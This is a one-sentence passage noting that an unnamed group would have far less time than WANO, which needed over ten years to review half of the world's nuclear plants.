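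They would also have much less time than WANO, which needed more than ten years to review half of the world's nuclear plants.
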